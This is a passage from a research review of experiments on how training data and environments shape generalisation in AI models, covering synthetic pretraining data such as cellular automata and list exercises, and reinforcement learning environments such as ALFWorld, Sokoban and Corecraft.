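The team then did the same in Genie 3. SIMA 2 trained in generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and was tested in generated countryside, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. This is the first demonstration that training in generated worlds carries over to different ones, but it is a modest one because most of the tasks consisted of finding something and walking to it. Gemini also did the scoring in both training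 and testing, so the countryside scores would have risen too if SIMA 2 had learned to do what Gemini scores highly. The ASKA experiment has a better check, since the improved agent also got much further through the actual game and built a shelter within an hour.

Training in ten virtual worlds taught SIMA 2 to act in an eleventh, but it also lowered the model's scores on standard tests, which SIMA 2 can take because, unlike AdA, it can still read and write. Its score fell by 8 per cent in programming, 15 per cent in competition mathematics and 20 per cent in science, relative to the original Gemini. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression and was mainly relieved that the loss wasn't worse, since training on mouse movements can wipe out a model's ability to hold a conversation. To prevent that, the team had mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the game data. Most of the game data taught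 SIMA 2 to imitate human players, so the scores are little evidence of what longer and harder practice of its own might do.

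## Experiments on the data that language models learn from

SIMA 2 owed much of its success in Minecraft to what Gemini had learned by predicting text. A text corpus counts as a training environment, even though a model can't act in it, because the text and the loss together determine all the feedback the model gets.

People wrote the text in this environment to sell bicycles, argue about films or explain photosynthesis, and AI developers later collected and filtered it. Nobody designed it to produce general ability, yet models that learned from it acquired abilities that their training never explicitly targeted. One is *in-context learning*, where a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For instance, a user might list ten customer comments, mark each A or B by an unstated rule, and find that the model marks an eleventh correctly.

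A designer would benefit from knowing which properties of text produce such abilities, but those properties occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Experimenters have therefore built artificial datasets in which they can change one property and keep the learner the same.

### Rare things that come in clusters

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained a transformer on handwritten characters instead of words. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. The characters came from a collection of 1,623, and in the basic version each kept the same label throughout training.

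In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call *bursty*, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. The network could produce its label either from earlier training or by copying it from earlier in the sequence. In the other sequences, the characters were selected at random, so copying rarely helped.

To find out which method the network had learned, the researchers showed it two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so it could not rely on labels it had memorized. Networks trained on more bursty sequences did better. Performance also improved as the number of characters in training rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when the researchers rotated and flipped the images to get 12,800. In-context learning appeared only when the training data had both burstiness and a large number of characters.

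Ordinary text has both properties. The name "Raskolnikov" is very rare in English but appears many times in one novel. A model trained on thousands of such names gains little from memorising each one and a lot from using the information about it in the last few pages.

In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels and one was chosen at random for each sequence. This fits the rule that Dunlap and Stephens tested on fruit flies, since the right label changes between sequences but not within one.

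Unfortunately, networks that got better at looking back got worse at remembering. Chan and colleagues found a way round this by making some characters much more common than others, so that the chance of drawing the character ranked x-th was

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29 per cent of draws, while the thousandth accounts for 0.01 per cent. At α = 1 the network did well at both remembering the common characters and learning new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, though the researchers call the match a coincidence and warn that the best value may differ in other set-ups.

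The ablations are careful, but they measure a very simple ability. The network only has to match a character to one it has just seen and copy the label. The experiments make it plausible, but do not show, that language models owe their in-context learning to burstiness and rare words. The type of network also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design, never beat chance on the new characters, even with the same number of parameters and the same data.

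### When a network stops relying on its old tasks

A larger number of characters helped, but Chan and colleagues couldn't say how many would be enough, or what the best possible learner would do. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a task where they could calculate this exactly. Each problem has the form

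y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The network sees up to 16 examples of x and y and has to predict the next y without being given the eight weights w. Each set of weights defines one task. The network trained on only M different tasks, but saw new examples each time.

There are two ideal ways to solve these problems. A *memoriser* has a list of the M training tasks and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

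exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. The alternative is *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that works out the weights from the examples and allows them to take any value.

Suppose each task has a single weight w, the only training tasks had w = 1 and w = 3, and a new task has w = 1.8. The network sees five examples with x = 1 and, ignoring noise, y = 1.8. The squared errors add up to 3.2 for the first training task and 7.2 for the second, so the memoriser assigns the first about 3,000 times as much probability and estimates that w is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression estimates 9/5.25, or about 1.71. With more examples like these, the ridge estimate approaches 1.8, while the memoriser's gets even closer to 1.

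On the training tasks, however, the memoriser has the lowest possible loss, so training directly rewards the network for memorising. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser, matching its performance on those tasks but doing badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, the network's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

Surprisingly, the effect of more training on the same tasks depended on M. If M was 2^14 (16,384) or less, more training made the network more like the memoriser. If M was 2^15 (32,768) or more, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though this left the training loss higher than it could have been. Beyond this threshold, the network solved new tasks almost as well as the best possible method. It could still solve the old tasks, but it no longer got the small extra accuracy that comes from recognising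 them.

So a designer who has too few tasks makes things worse by training on them for longer, at least in this setting. She also needs to know where the threshold is, and it moves:

- **Harder problems:** It was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks for problems with 8, 16 and 32 weights. This is encouraging, because the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, while the threshold only doubled each time the number of weights did.
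- **Regularisation:** Penalising large parameters lowered the threshold, as Ngo might have hoped, but it also made the predictions less accurate.
- **Network size:** A small network had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12. Making it wider or deeper *raised* the threshold, probably because a larger network can memorise more.

Given the effect of network size, a designer can't assume that a bigger model will need fewer tasks. The effect isn't universal, though, since larger networks generalised better from the same 500 levels on Procgen.

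Raventós and colleagues give the clearest evidence in this field that variety can change *how* a network solves a problem. Their new tasks are still linear regressions, though, so the generalisation is in-domain. They also point out that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them. A designer therefore can't tell whether the internet contains more or fewer tasks than the threshold.

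### Learning chess from black and white cells

A test of cross-domain transfer needs training data unrelated to the test. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) generated theirs with *elementary cellular automata*. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

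Some rules quickly turn the whole row a single colour, some produce repeating stripes, and some produce patterns that look chaotic. A few, including Rule 110, produce moving structures that collide and interact. Rule 110 can in principle carry out any computation.

The researchers trained a separate model for each rule, using GPT-2, a small language model design, to predict the rows that the rule produced. They then froze each model's inner layers and trained only its input and output layers on three new tasks. Two were puzzles about coloured shapes, and in the harder one the shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The third was to predict the next move in games between strong chess players.

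Networks trained on more complex automata learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately. The correlation between complexity and performance was statistically significant for all three tasks. Because the networks' inner layers were fixed after training on the automata, whatever in those layers helped with chess must have come from that training.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that performance peaked at an intermediate level of complexity, the "edge of chaos", where a system is hard to predict but still has structure. This claim has weaker support, because the measured trend is upwards and they judged the peak qualitatively from the graphs. The peak rests partly on a few chaotic rules, such as Rule 105, whose networks did badly on the harder puzzle and at chess. As a group, networks trained on chaotic rules still did better on the puzzles than those trained on simple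 ones.

The benefit of training on complex rules is surprising, because every network could have solved its training task by learning eight bits and looking only at the latest row. Networks trained on complex rules also looked at earlier rows, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this more elaborate solution is what carried over to the new tasks. Predicting five steps ahead instead of one made the training task harder but generally worsened performance on the new tasks, so difficulty alone didn't produce the benefit.

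The paper conjectures that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity", which goes far beyond the evidence. Learning to predict chess moves somewhat better than a network with a random interior is far from playing good chess, let alone general intelligence.

### Random automata as a warm-up for text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on data from automata could help a language model predict text. They suspected that text is good training data because of its structure rather than its meaning, in which case other structured data might have some of the same benefit.

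A *neural cellular automaton* replaces the table of eight bits with a small neural network. To generate one training sequence, a computer does the following:

1. It gives the small network random parameters, which never change afterwards. This network is the rule.
2. It fills a 12-by-12 grid with random digits from 0 to 9.
3. It applies the rule to each cell and its eight neighbours to get the next grid, and repeats this many times. The edges wrap around, so every cell has eight neighbours.
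4. It cuts each grid into 36 blocks of two by two cells and turns each block into a token. With ten digits and four cells, there are 10,000 possible tokens.

A sequence can have up to 2,048 tokens, enough for about 54 grids. The language model has to predict each token from the earlier ones. Every sequence has a new rule, which makes it a new task in the terms of the regression experiment, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and can't rely on a memorized one.

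Many random rules are useless. They produce a frozen grid or something close to noise. Lee and colleagues sort them with gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files, and calculate

r = 100 × (compressed size / original size)

A repetitive sequence compresses well and so has a low r. Most experiments used only sequences with r above 50. This filter takes little compute, but it is crude because pure noise also compresses badly and so passes.

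The language model trained on 164 million of these tokens and then on ordinary text. The main measure was *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. The warm-up lowered its final perplexity by 6 per cent and let it reach the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times faster, after about 61 billion tokens. For a model about half the size, the reduction was 4 per cent and the speed-up was 1.3 times. On a different web corpus, the reduction shrank with size, from 8.6 per cent for the smallest model to 5.8 per cent for the largest. The benefit was therefore still present at 3 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether it grows or shrinks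 with size.

To check whether any extra training before the main run would have produced the same gain, Lee and colleagues warmed up other models on text. The models warmed up on automata did better, even when the text warm-up was ten times as long, at 1.6 billion tokens. In that comparison, the automata model converged 1.4 times faster and finished with a perplexity 5 per cent lower.

All these models went on to read billions of tokens of text, so a little more text probably added little. The result therefore doesn't show that 164 million tokens of automata are worth more than 1.6 billion tokens of text, but the automata did give the model something that further text was slow to provide. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new model first learns shallow patterns from text, such as which words tend to occur together, while an automaton offers no such patterns and forces the model to infer a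 rule. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

### Small gains on reasoning, and different recipes for code and text

Lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Lee and colleagues let models with 1.6 billion parameters try each problem 32 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The warm-up raised the score from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, a statistically significant but small gain of one extra problem in 77. The gain was much larger on BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of tasks, where models given four attempts scored 36.5 per cent, compared with 25.9 without a warm-up and 29.7 after a warm-up on text. On a programming test, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

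The best automata also depended on what the model would be trained on afterwards. The most complex automata, with r above 50, worked best for web text, while those with r between 30 and 40 worked best for computer code. Web text itself also has a higher r (60 to 70) than code (32). Lee and colleagues say that mathematics, whose corpus compresses about as poorly as web text, also benefits from the more complex automata.

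They conclude that a designer should match the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target. If this holds for more corpora, it will be useful to people who build small models for one purpose. It is less useful for building general capability, which has no single target to match. A designer could mix many kinds of automata, but would then lose the advantage of choosing the right one.

Complexity is also hard to adjust. Automata with two digits kept improving results as the model trained on more of them, while the benefit from automata with 10 or 15 digits levelled off. More complex rules can produce more complex behaviour, but most randomly chosen ones may not.

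### Sorting lists and removing duplicates

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used even simpler data. Its models learned to sort lists, reverse them, remove duplicates, merge two lists, or match brackets before training on ordinary data.

The first experiment tested what each exercise taught a tiny transformer. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on each of four test tasks after further training on that task. "Recall" means finding the right item in a long list, and "reversed addition" means adding numbers with their digits written backwards, which makes carrying easier.

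| Warm-up | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Rule 110 automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Parts of both networks | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Training a network to remove duplicates helped it with sorting but badly harmed its reversed addition, while training on Rule 110 did the opposite. This is a clear case of interference between tasks, and neither exercise made the network better in general.

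For the last row, the researchers took the *attention layers*, which let a transformer look back at earlier tokens, from the network trained to remove duplicates. They took the other main layers, which process each position separately, from the Rule 110 network. The combination beat the untreated network on all four tasks. On recall it did far better than either source network, so one of them must have learned something useful that its other layers interfered with. The researchers chose this pair because the two networks had complementary strengths on the same tests, so the method may not work as well for other pairs.

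Two controls also ruled out simpler explanations. The benefit vanished when the training sequences were shuffled, which keeps the same symbols but destroys their order. Shuffling the trained parameters within each layer made accuracy drop dramatically, so the warm-up did more than give the parameters a convenient size.

Short warm-ups had a large effect in experiments with more ordinary data. A model first trained on 2.1 million tokens of list exercises needed only 55 per cent of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same loss, so each token of exercises replaced about 140 tokens of text. The model needed 67 per cent of the usual data for code and 86 per cent for mathematics, where the warm-up was about five times as long. More exercises didn't always help. The warm-ups also improved models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

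Jiang and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about which layers hold the useful learning from a warm-up. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers mattered most for both web text and code. Jiang and colleagues found the same for code, but for natural language they got better results by keeping the other layers and restarting the attention layers from scratch. The two groups used different data and models, so both may be right about their own case, but nobody yet has a general account of what a warm-up teaches.

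### Why a stack worked and a queue didn't

Perplexity may also fail to reflect what a warm-up changes. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep track of a *stack*, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. If a program adds A, adds B, removes one item and adds C, the stack contains A and C. The models were given a long series of such steps and had to output the final contents. The stack data were about 1 per cent as large as the text the models were trained on afterwards.

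The researchers then tested the models on questions that need several steps, such as who the mother of a film's director was. After fine-tuning on each test, models with the warm-up scored up to 3.9 points higher than ordinary models on a 100-point measure of how well an answer's words match the correct answer. Their perplexity on text was about the same, and slightly worse at the larger of the two sizes, so someone choosing training data by perplexity alone would have missed the benefit.

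The gains appeared on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare two separate facts, such as which of two people was born first.

They also depended on using a stack rather than a *queue*, a detail that most designers would have thought trivial. In a queue, the first item in is the first out, so the same four steps leave B and C. Models warmed up on a queue instead of a stack did worse on the questions than models with no warm-up, although their loss on text was similar. A designer who tried the queue first might have concluded that this type of exercise was useless.

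These results point to different answers to Ngo's question of whether many environments or only a few lead to general ability. Training on random automata helps with language even though nobody chose the individual rules, which suggests that useful structure is easy to find. But if replacing a stack with a queue can turn a gain into a loss, a particular ability may depend on features that nobody would have thought to look for.

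The stack exercise helped most at the start of training. It helped less in the middle of training on text, and when it came after that training, it gave no average benefit on the questions. On an artificial test of following long chains, models that practised with the stack after text did worse than models that never practised with it. The advantage from early practice lasted through more than two billion tokens of text.

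### The case for reading the text again

The obvious alternative to a warm-up on synthetic data is to train on more text, or to repeat the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) found that even when text was scarce, repeating it was more useful than any of the synthetic corpora in its tests. Models gradually lost what they had learned from synthetic data once they began training on text. Improving the text-only baseline also closed its gap with the warmed-up models. The paper concludes that putting all the synthetic data at the beginning is a poor way to use them, not that they are useless.

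This is close to the opposite of what Shinnick and colleagues found about timing. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A model can lose its early advantage in predicting text and still be better at answering questions that take several steps, since that benefit didn't show up in perplexity. The choice of synthetic data may matter too. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, an earlier experiment with bracket sequences and a billion-parameter model lowered perplexity by only about 2 per cent, much less than Lee's automata did.

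Still, the criticism partly applies to the automaton results. Lee and colleagues trained on each text corpus only once in the main stage, so their experiments don't show whether a second pass would have helped as much as the automata did. But the benefit lasted through 98 billion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that text erases it.

Researchers also disagree about why the benefit occurs. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky showed in 2020 that training on music or code could help a network with natural language, as *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) recounts. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the benefit persists in larger models, but rejects the common explanation that such data prepare a model for grammar.

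Even the larger models in these experiments were small by current standards. Lee's biggest model had 3 billion parameters, and the models that learned from stacks had at most 360 million. The leading language models train on trillions of tokens, and with that much text a model may eventually learn whatever it would have learned from the automata. If so, the warm-up would reduce the resources needed for training without making the final model more capable. In the estimate C/p, it would lower C, the resources each attempt takes, without changing p, the chance of success.

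None of these experiments removed the need for text. The automata made up less than 0.2 per cent of the largest model's training data. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to reverse the proportions, so that a model learns to reason from synthetic data and then learns meaning from a small, carefully chosen set of texts. They leave open whether this can work. Automata contain no facts about medicine or French verbs, so a model trained only on them would need another source for these, however good it was at inferring rules.

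## Experiments on reinforcement learning environments for language models

After training a language model on text, developers usually train it further on tasks whose results a program can check. Researchers can train copies of one model in different environments made of such tasks, then compare how well the copies do on tasks that were not in their training.

### How to build one

A reinforcement learning environment for a language model needs a supply of tasks, a way for the model to act, and a check that produces the reward. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 such environments for reasoning problems. In one, the model has to sort a generated list of numbers without running any code, and longer lists make the problem harder. The environment sorts the same list with an ordinary program and compares the answers.

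The checker doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. Solving a large Sudoku can take a lot of work, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at its rows, columns and blocks. For integration, the generator can pick a function, differentiate it, and give the model the derivative to integrate.

Liu and colleagues published an example of what a model has to do in a single attempt at Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player must push a box onto a target and can't pull it. The model receives a list of coordinates, written as (row, column) from the top left. The player is at (4, 3), the box is directly above at (3, 3), and the target is at (2, 1). The model writes out its reasoning and chooses up, down, left or right, and the environment replies with the new coordinates.

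From this position, the solution is up, right, up, left, left. The first move pushes the box up one square, the next two take the player round to its right side, and the last two push it onto the target. Starting with two pushes up would make the puzzle unsolvable, because the box would be against the top wall and the player could never get above it to push it down. In the published example, the model had already used 27 moves. Its output described the box as in front of it, and it then moved right, into a wall.

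A solved puzzle earns 10 and a failure earns 0, with 0.1 deducted for each invalid action. The model makes eight attempts at every puzzle, and the GRPO algorithm compares their scores. It applies each attempt's advantage to every move in that attempt, so training also makes the pointless moves in a successful attempt more likely.

Many useful tasks have no single right answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to write small web applications, which they scored in stages. An application with broken code gets 0, and one that fails when it runs gets 0.1. One that runs gets

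R = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P)

where P is the total penalty for missing or faulty features. A dead button with a penalty of 0.25 would leave a score of 0.8. This is partial credit, like the rewards for simpler functions that allowed EQU to evolve in Avida. But a language model judges the features, so the reward is only as good as its judgement.

### Four environments, each tested on the other three

Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to identify which features of an environment matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the model has to find a product that fits a description. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, such as putting two knives in a drawer. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory where the model might have to test whether a substance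 conducts electricity. Sokoban is a puzzle game where the model has to push boxes onto marked squares.

The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers first had it imitate expert demonstrations there, mixed with recorded attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of this warmed-up model by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tasks each copy completed, with an asterisk for the environment it trained in:

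| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8* | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2* |

Training in Sokoban left the model better at SciWorld (13.0 per cent) than training in ALFWorld did (10.0 per cent). This is surprising, because Sokoban is an abstract grid, while ALFWorld, like SciWorld, involves moving between rooms and handling objects. Liu and colleagues concluded that realism was not the main influence on transfer.

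However, the warmed-up model had scored 18.0 per cent on SciWorld before this training, so practising Sokoban made it worse at science tasks, though less so than practising housework did. All twelve cross-domain scores in the table are below their starting values. The experiment therefore shows which environments damaged other abilities least, and none of them made this model more general.

To explain the differences, the researchers proposed two features. *State information richness* is how much the model has to read at each step, measured in characters. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to form a long plan, measured by the average length of an attempt. To measure robustness, they ranked the copies on each unfamiliar environment and added the ranks, so the best possible score is 3 and the worst is 9.

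| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two most robust environments involve a lot of reading and long attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld involves little reading. But neither feature matches the ranking by itself. Liu and colleagues also looked for features after seeing the ranking. Four environments can be ranked in 24 orders, so someone who tries ten irrelevant features has about a one in three chance of finding at least one that matches perfectly. The researchers call this part of their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

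The measure of planning is also doubtful, because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. A model that fails 85 per cent of the time averages at least 42.5 steps, however short the solutions are. The four environments rank in the same order by steps per attempt as by the warmed-up model's failure rate. "Planning complexity" may therefore mean little more than difficulty for this model, which could spend 27 moves on a Sokoban puzzle that can be solved in five.

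Another possible explanation is that a model may forget more the more it specialises, since the copy trained in ALFWorld improved most at its own tasks and the copy trained in SciWorld improved least. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained in Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there (68 points) exceeded ALFWorld's (61). Sokoban kept its better overall ranking, but the Sokoban copy's SciWorld score fell to 9.7 per cent, slightly below the ALFWorld copy's 10.0. The most striking comparison in the study therefore disappears when the two copies have improved by similar amounts in their own environments.

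### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues then changed one of the features directly, which gives much better evidence than a correlation. In half the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the model's input, such as a rusty pan in an ALFWorld kitchen, advertisements in WebShop, or unreachable objects outside the walls in Sokoban. The goals, rules and rewards stayed the same.

For copies of the warmed-up model, this raised total scores in unfamiliar environments by 7 per cent after training in ALFWorld, 33 per cent after WebShop and 6 per cent after Sokoban. A second starting model had practised briefly in WebShop but had not imitated any demonstrations. Its published scores imply gains of 20, 22 and 30 per cent, somewhat less than the percentages printed beside them. Even with the extra text, 14 of the 15 cross-domain scores for the two starting models were lower than before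 training.

The intervention supports adding distractions to an environment, but it doesn't show that richness caused the improvement. The added text changed from state to state, so it also made the training data more varied and may have discouraged the model from relying on exact wording. Adding the same paragraph to every state would increase the number of characters without adding variety, which would help separate the two explanations.

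Liu and colleagues didn't manipulate planning complexity, which they thought was hard to change without changing how the environment works. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since described a way to do something similar. Its software wraps an existing environment and changes what happens around it, while keeping the original checker. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the wrapper can hide the mug in a drawer first, or require the agent to heat a potato afterwards. In reinforcement learning, agents trained on altered environments scored up to 6.5 points higher than agents trained on the originals. But the software picks alterations to target each agent's weaknesses, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of longer plans.

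Liu and colleagues found even larger effects when they trained and tested the model without the written reasoning they normally allowed before each action. The copy trained in ALFWorld still completed 73 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, but its WebShop score fell from 30.5 to 1.0 per cent. The demonstrations also mattered. They did not include Sokoban, and later training in WebShop cut the warmed-up model's Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0. After the same training, the model without demonstrations went from 12.5 to 12.8.

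### The best environment depends on the model

Liu and colleagues used only one small model and four environments, so they could not tell whether the ranking would hold for other learners. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with five environments and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, the experiment used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The table shows the average change, in points, on the four environments that the model did not train in.

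| Trained in | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | −0.7 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +4.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +1.4 | −3.2 |

TextCraft was the worst training environment for the smaller model and the best for the larger one. Training in BabyAI raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15 to 28 but cut the larger model's from 29 to 10.

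Most of these changes are positive, whereas Llama usually got worse. For example, training in ALFWorld lowered Llama's WebShop score but raised the scores of both Qwen models. The studies differ in their scoring and training details as well as their models, so it is hard to say what caused the disagreement. But a designer can't assume that a ranking of environments from one learner applies to another.

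Scores also rose far less outside the training environment than inside it, where the gains ranged from 15 to 79 points. Models generalised much better within a single environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger model's score on hard ones rose from 17 to 78. Practising easy tasks before hard ones usually gave the best results, which supports using a curriculum. Xi and colleagues also report that training in several environments, one after another or mixed together, gave better overall results.

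### A simulated computer shop

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, give realism much more credit than Liu and colleagues do. They work for Surge AI, which built the paper's environment, Corecraft. It simulates the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, and the model can use 23 tools to search or change them. The records have conflicting dates and missing entries, as a real company's might.

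Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task. For example, a reply might have to point out that a customer's power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A language model checks the final reply against the list, and the reward is the proportion of requirements the reply meets. A reply that meets four out of five gets 0.8, but the task counts as passed only if the reply meets all five.

They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 new Corecraft tasks rose from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent. It also improved on tests by other researchers:

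| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The improvement on Toolathlon is the best evidence of transfer, because the benchmark's tasks include marking students' work and managing servers. The trained model passed 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before training. It also took more turns per task, 33 instead of 28, so it may have partly learned to check more before answering. That habit would help in many jobs, but learning it is a much smaller achievement than learning to do each job.

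Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to realistic work, varied and difficult tasks, and scoring rules written by experts. They trained in only one environment, which had all three features, so they can't separate the features' effects. A simpler shop with the same tools might have produced the same gains. They list the necessary ablations as future work, including versions with synthetic tasks, simpler scoring and fewer records.

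Corecraft shows that a realistic environment can improve a large model on fairly distant tasks, which ALFWorld did not do for a small Llama model. But the two experiments differ in almost everything else as well, so Corecraft doesn't contradict the finding in Liu's study that realism mattered little.

### Adding more environments

Other experiments vary the number of environments a model trains in. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 per cent with no training environments to 38.5 per cent with 1,978. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. *EnvScaler* (2026) found that the biggest gain came from the first 20 environments, although in that comparison the models imitated recorded attempts instead of learning by reinforcement.

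*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports no sign of scores levelling off as environments are added. Its environments come from software projects, and the model is tested on building a complete project. The score rose from 23.8 per cent to 36.5 per cent with about 3,000 environments and to 46.4 per cent with 5,577. The paper describes the gains as more pronounced after the first 3,000 environments, but they were slightly smaller per environment, at 3.8 points per thousand compared with 4.2 for the first 3,000.

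*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the first should help more even if every environment were equally useful. More interestingly, its 85 environments produced better scores than much larger rival collections, so the number of environments is evidently not all that matters.

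It is also unclear what these studies are counting. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks in the same world, and adding worlds that work differently. Under its definition, two environments differ only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them. This is a sensible minimum, but a hotel database and an airline database would still count as different even if only their labels differed. This matters for systems such as AgentScaler, which, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), treats every tool as a way of reading from or writing to a database so that it can generate many combinations.

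Adding environments usually adds training data too. *EnvScaler*, for instance, included more environments by using a larger share of the same dataset. A fair test would keep the total amount of training fixed and divide it among more environments, as the Procgen experiments did with game levels.

Zeng and colleagues come closer to this, because each of their environments can generate as many problems as training requires. They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on up to 256 others. Models trained on more environments consistently did better on the 50 test environments. This transfer is broader than solving the same problem with longer lists, but narrower than general capability requires, because all the environments are text problems from the same team, and many are puzzles, algorithms or mathematics.

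The environments also adjust their own difficulty. Whenever the model solves 90 per cent of problems at the current hardest level, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest. With fixed difficulty, models either ran out of useful problems or learned slowly because most problems were too hard.

DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model compares different types of training environment. The company had a language model generate more than 1,800 environments for general tool use. Training on these tasks improved scores on separate tests of tool use, whereas training only on coding and web search, which also involve tools, did not. The generated tasks may have helped because they resembled the tests more closely.

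### From code or poker to mathematics

Studies of single-answer problems have found uneven transfer across subjects. In 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared training on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but mostly needed direct training to improve at the other three. The researchers point out that mathematics, code and science are common in the text models learn from. This suggests that practice on one subject may help a model use what it already knows about another.

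The training method also affects which abilities a model keeps. Maggie Huan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning retained more of their other abilities than models trained to imitate worked solutions. Training by imitation may therefore cause some of the failures to transfer that people blame on mathematics problems.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training Llama-3.1-8B on 25,000 real programming contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four kinds of exercise, or environments. The synthetic problems produced better results on mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach. The paper attributes this to the number of environments, but the two sets also differed in whether the problems were real or synthetic. A fairer comparison would use 20,000 synthetic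 problems of one kind and 20,000 spread over four.

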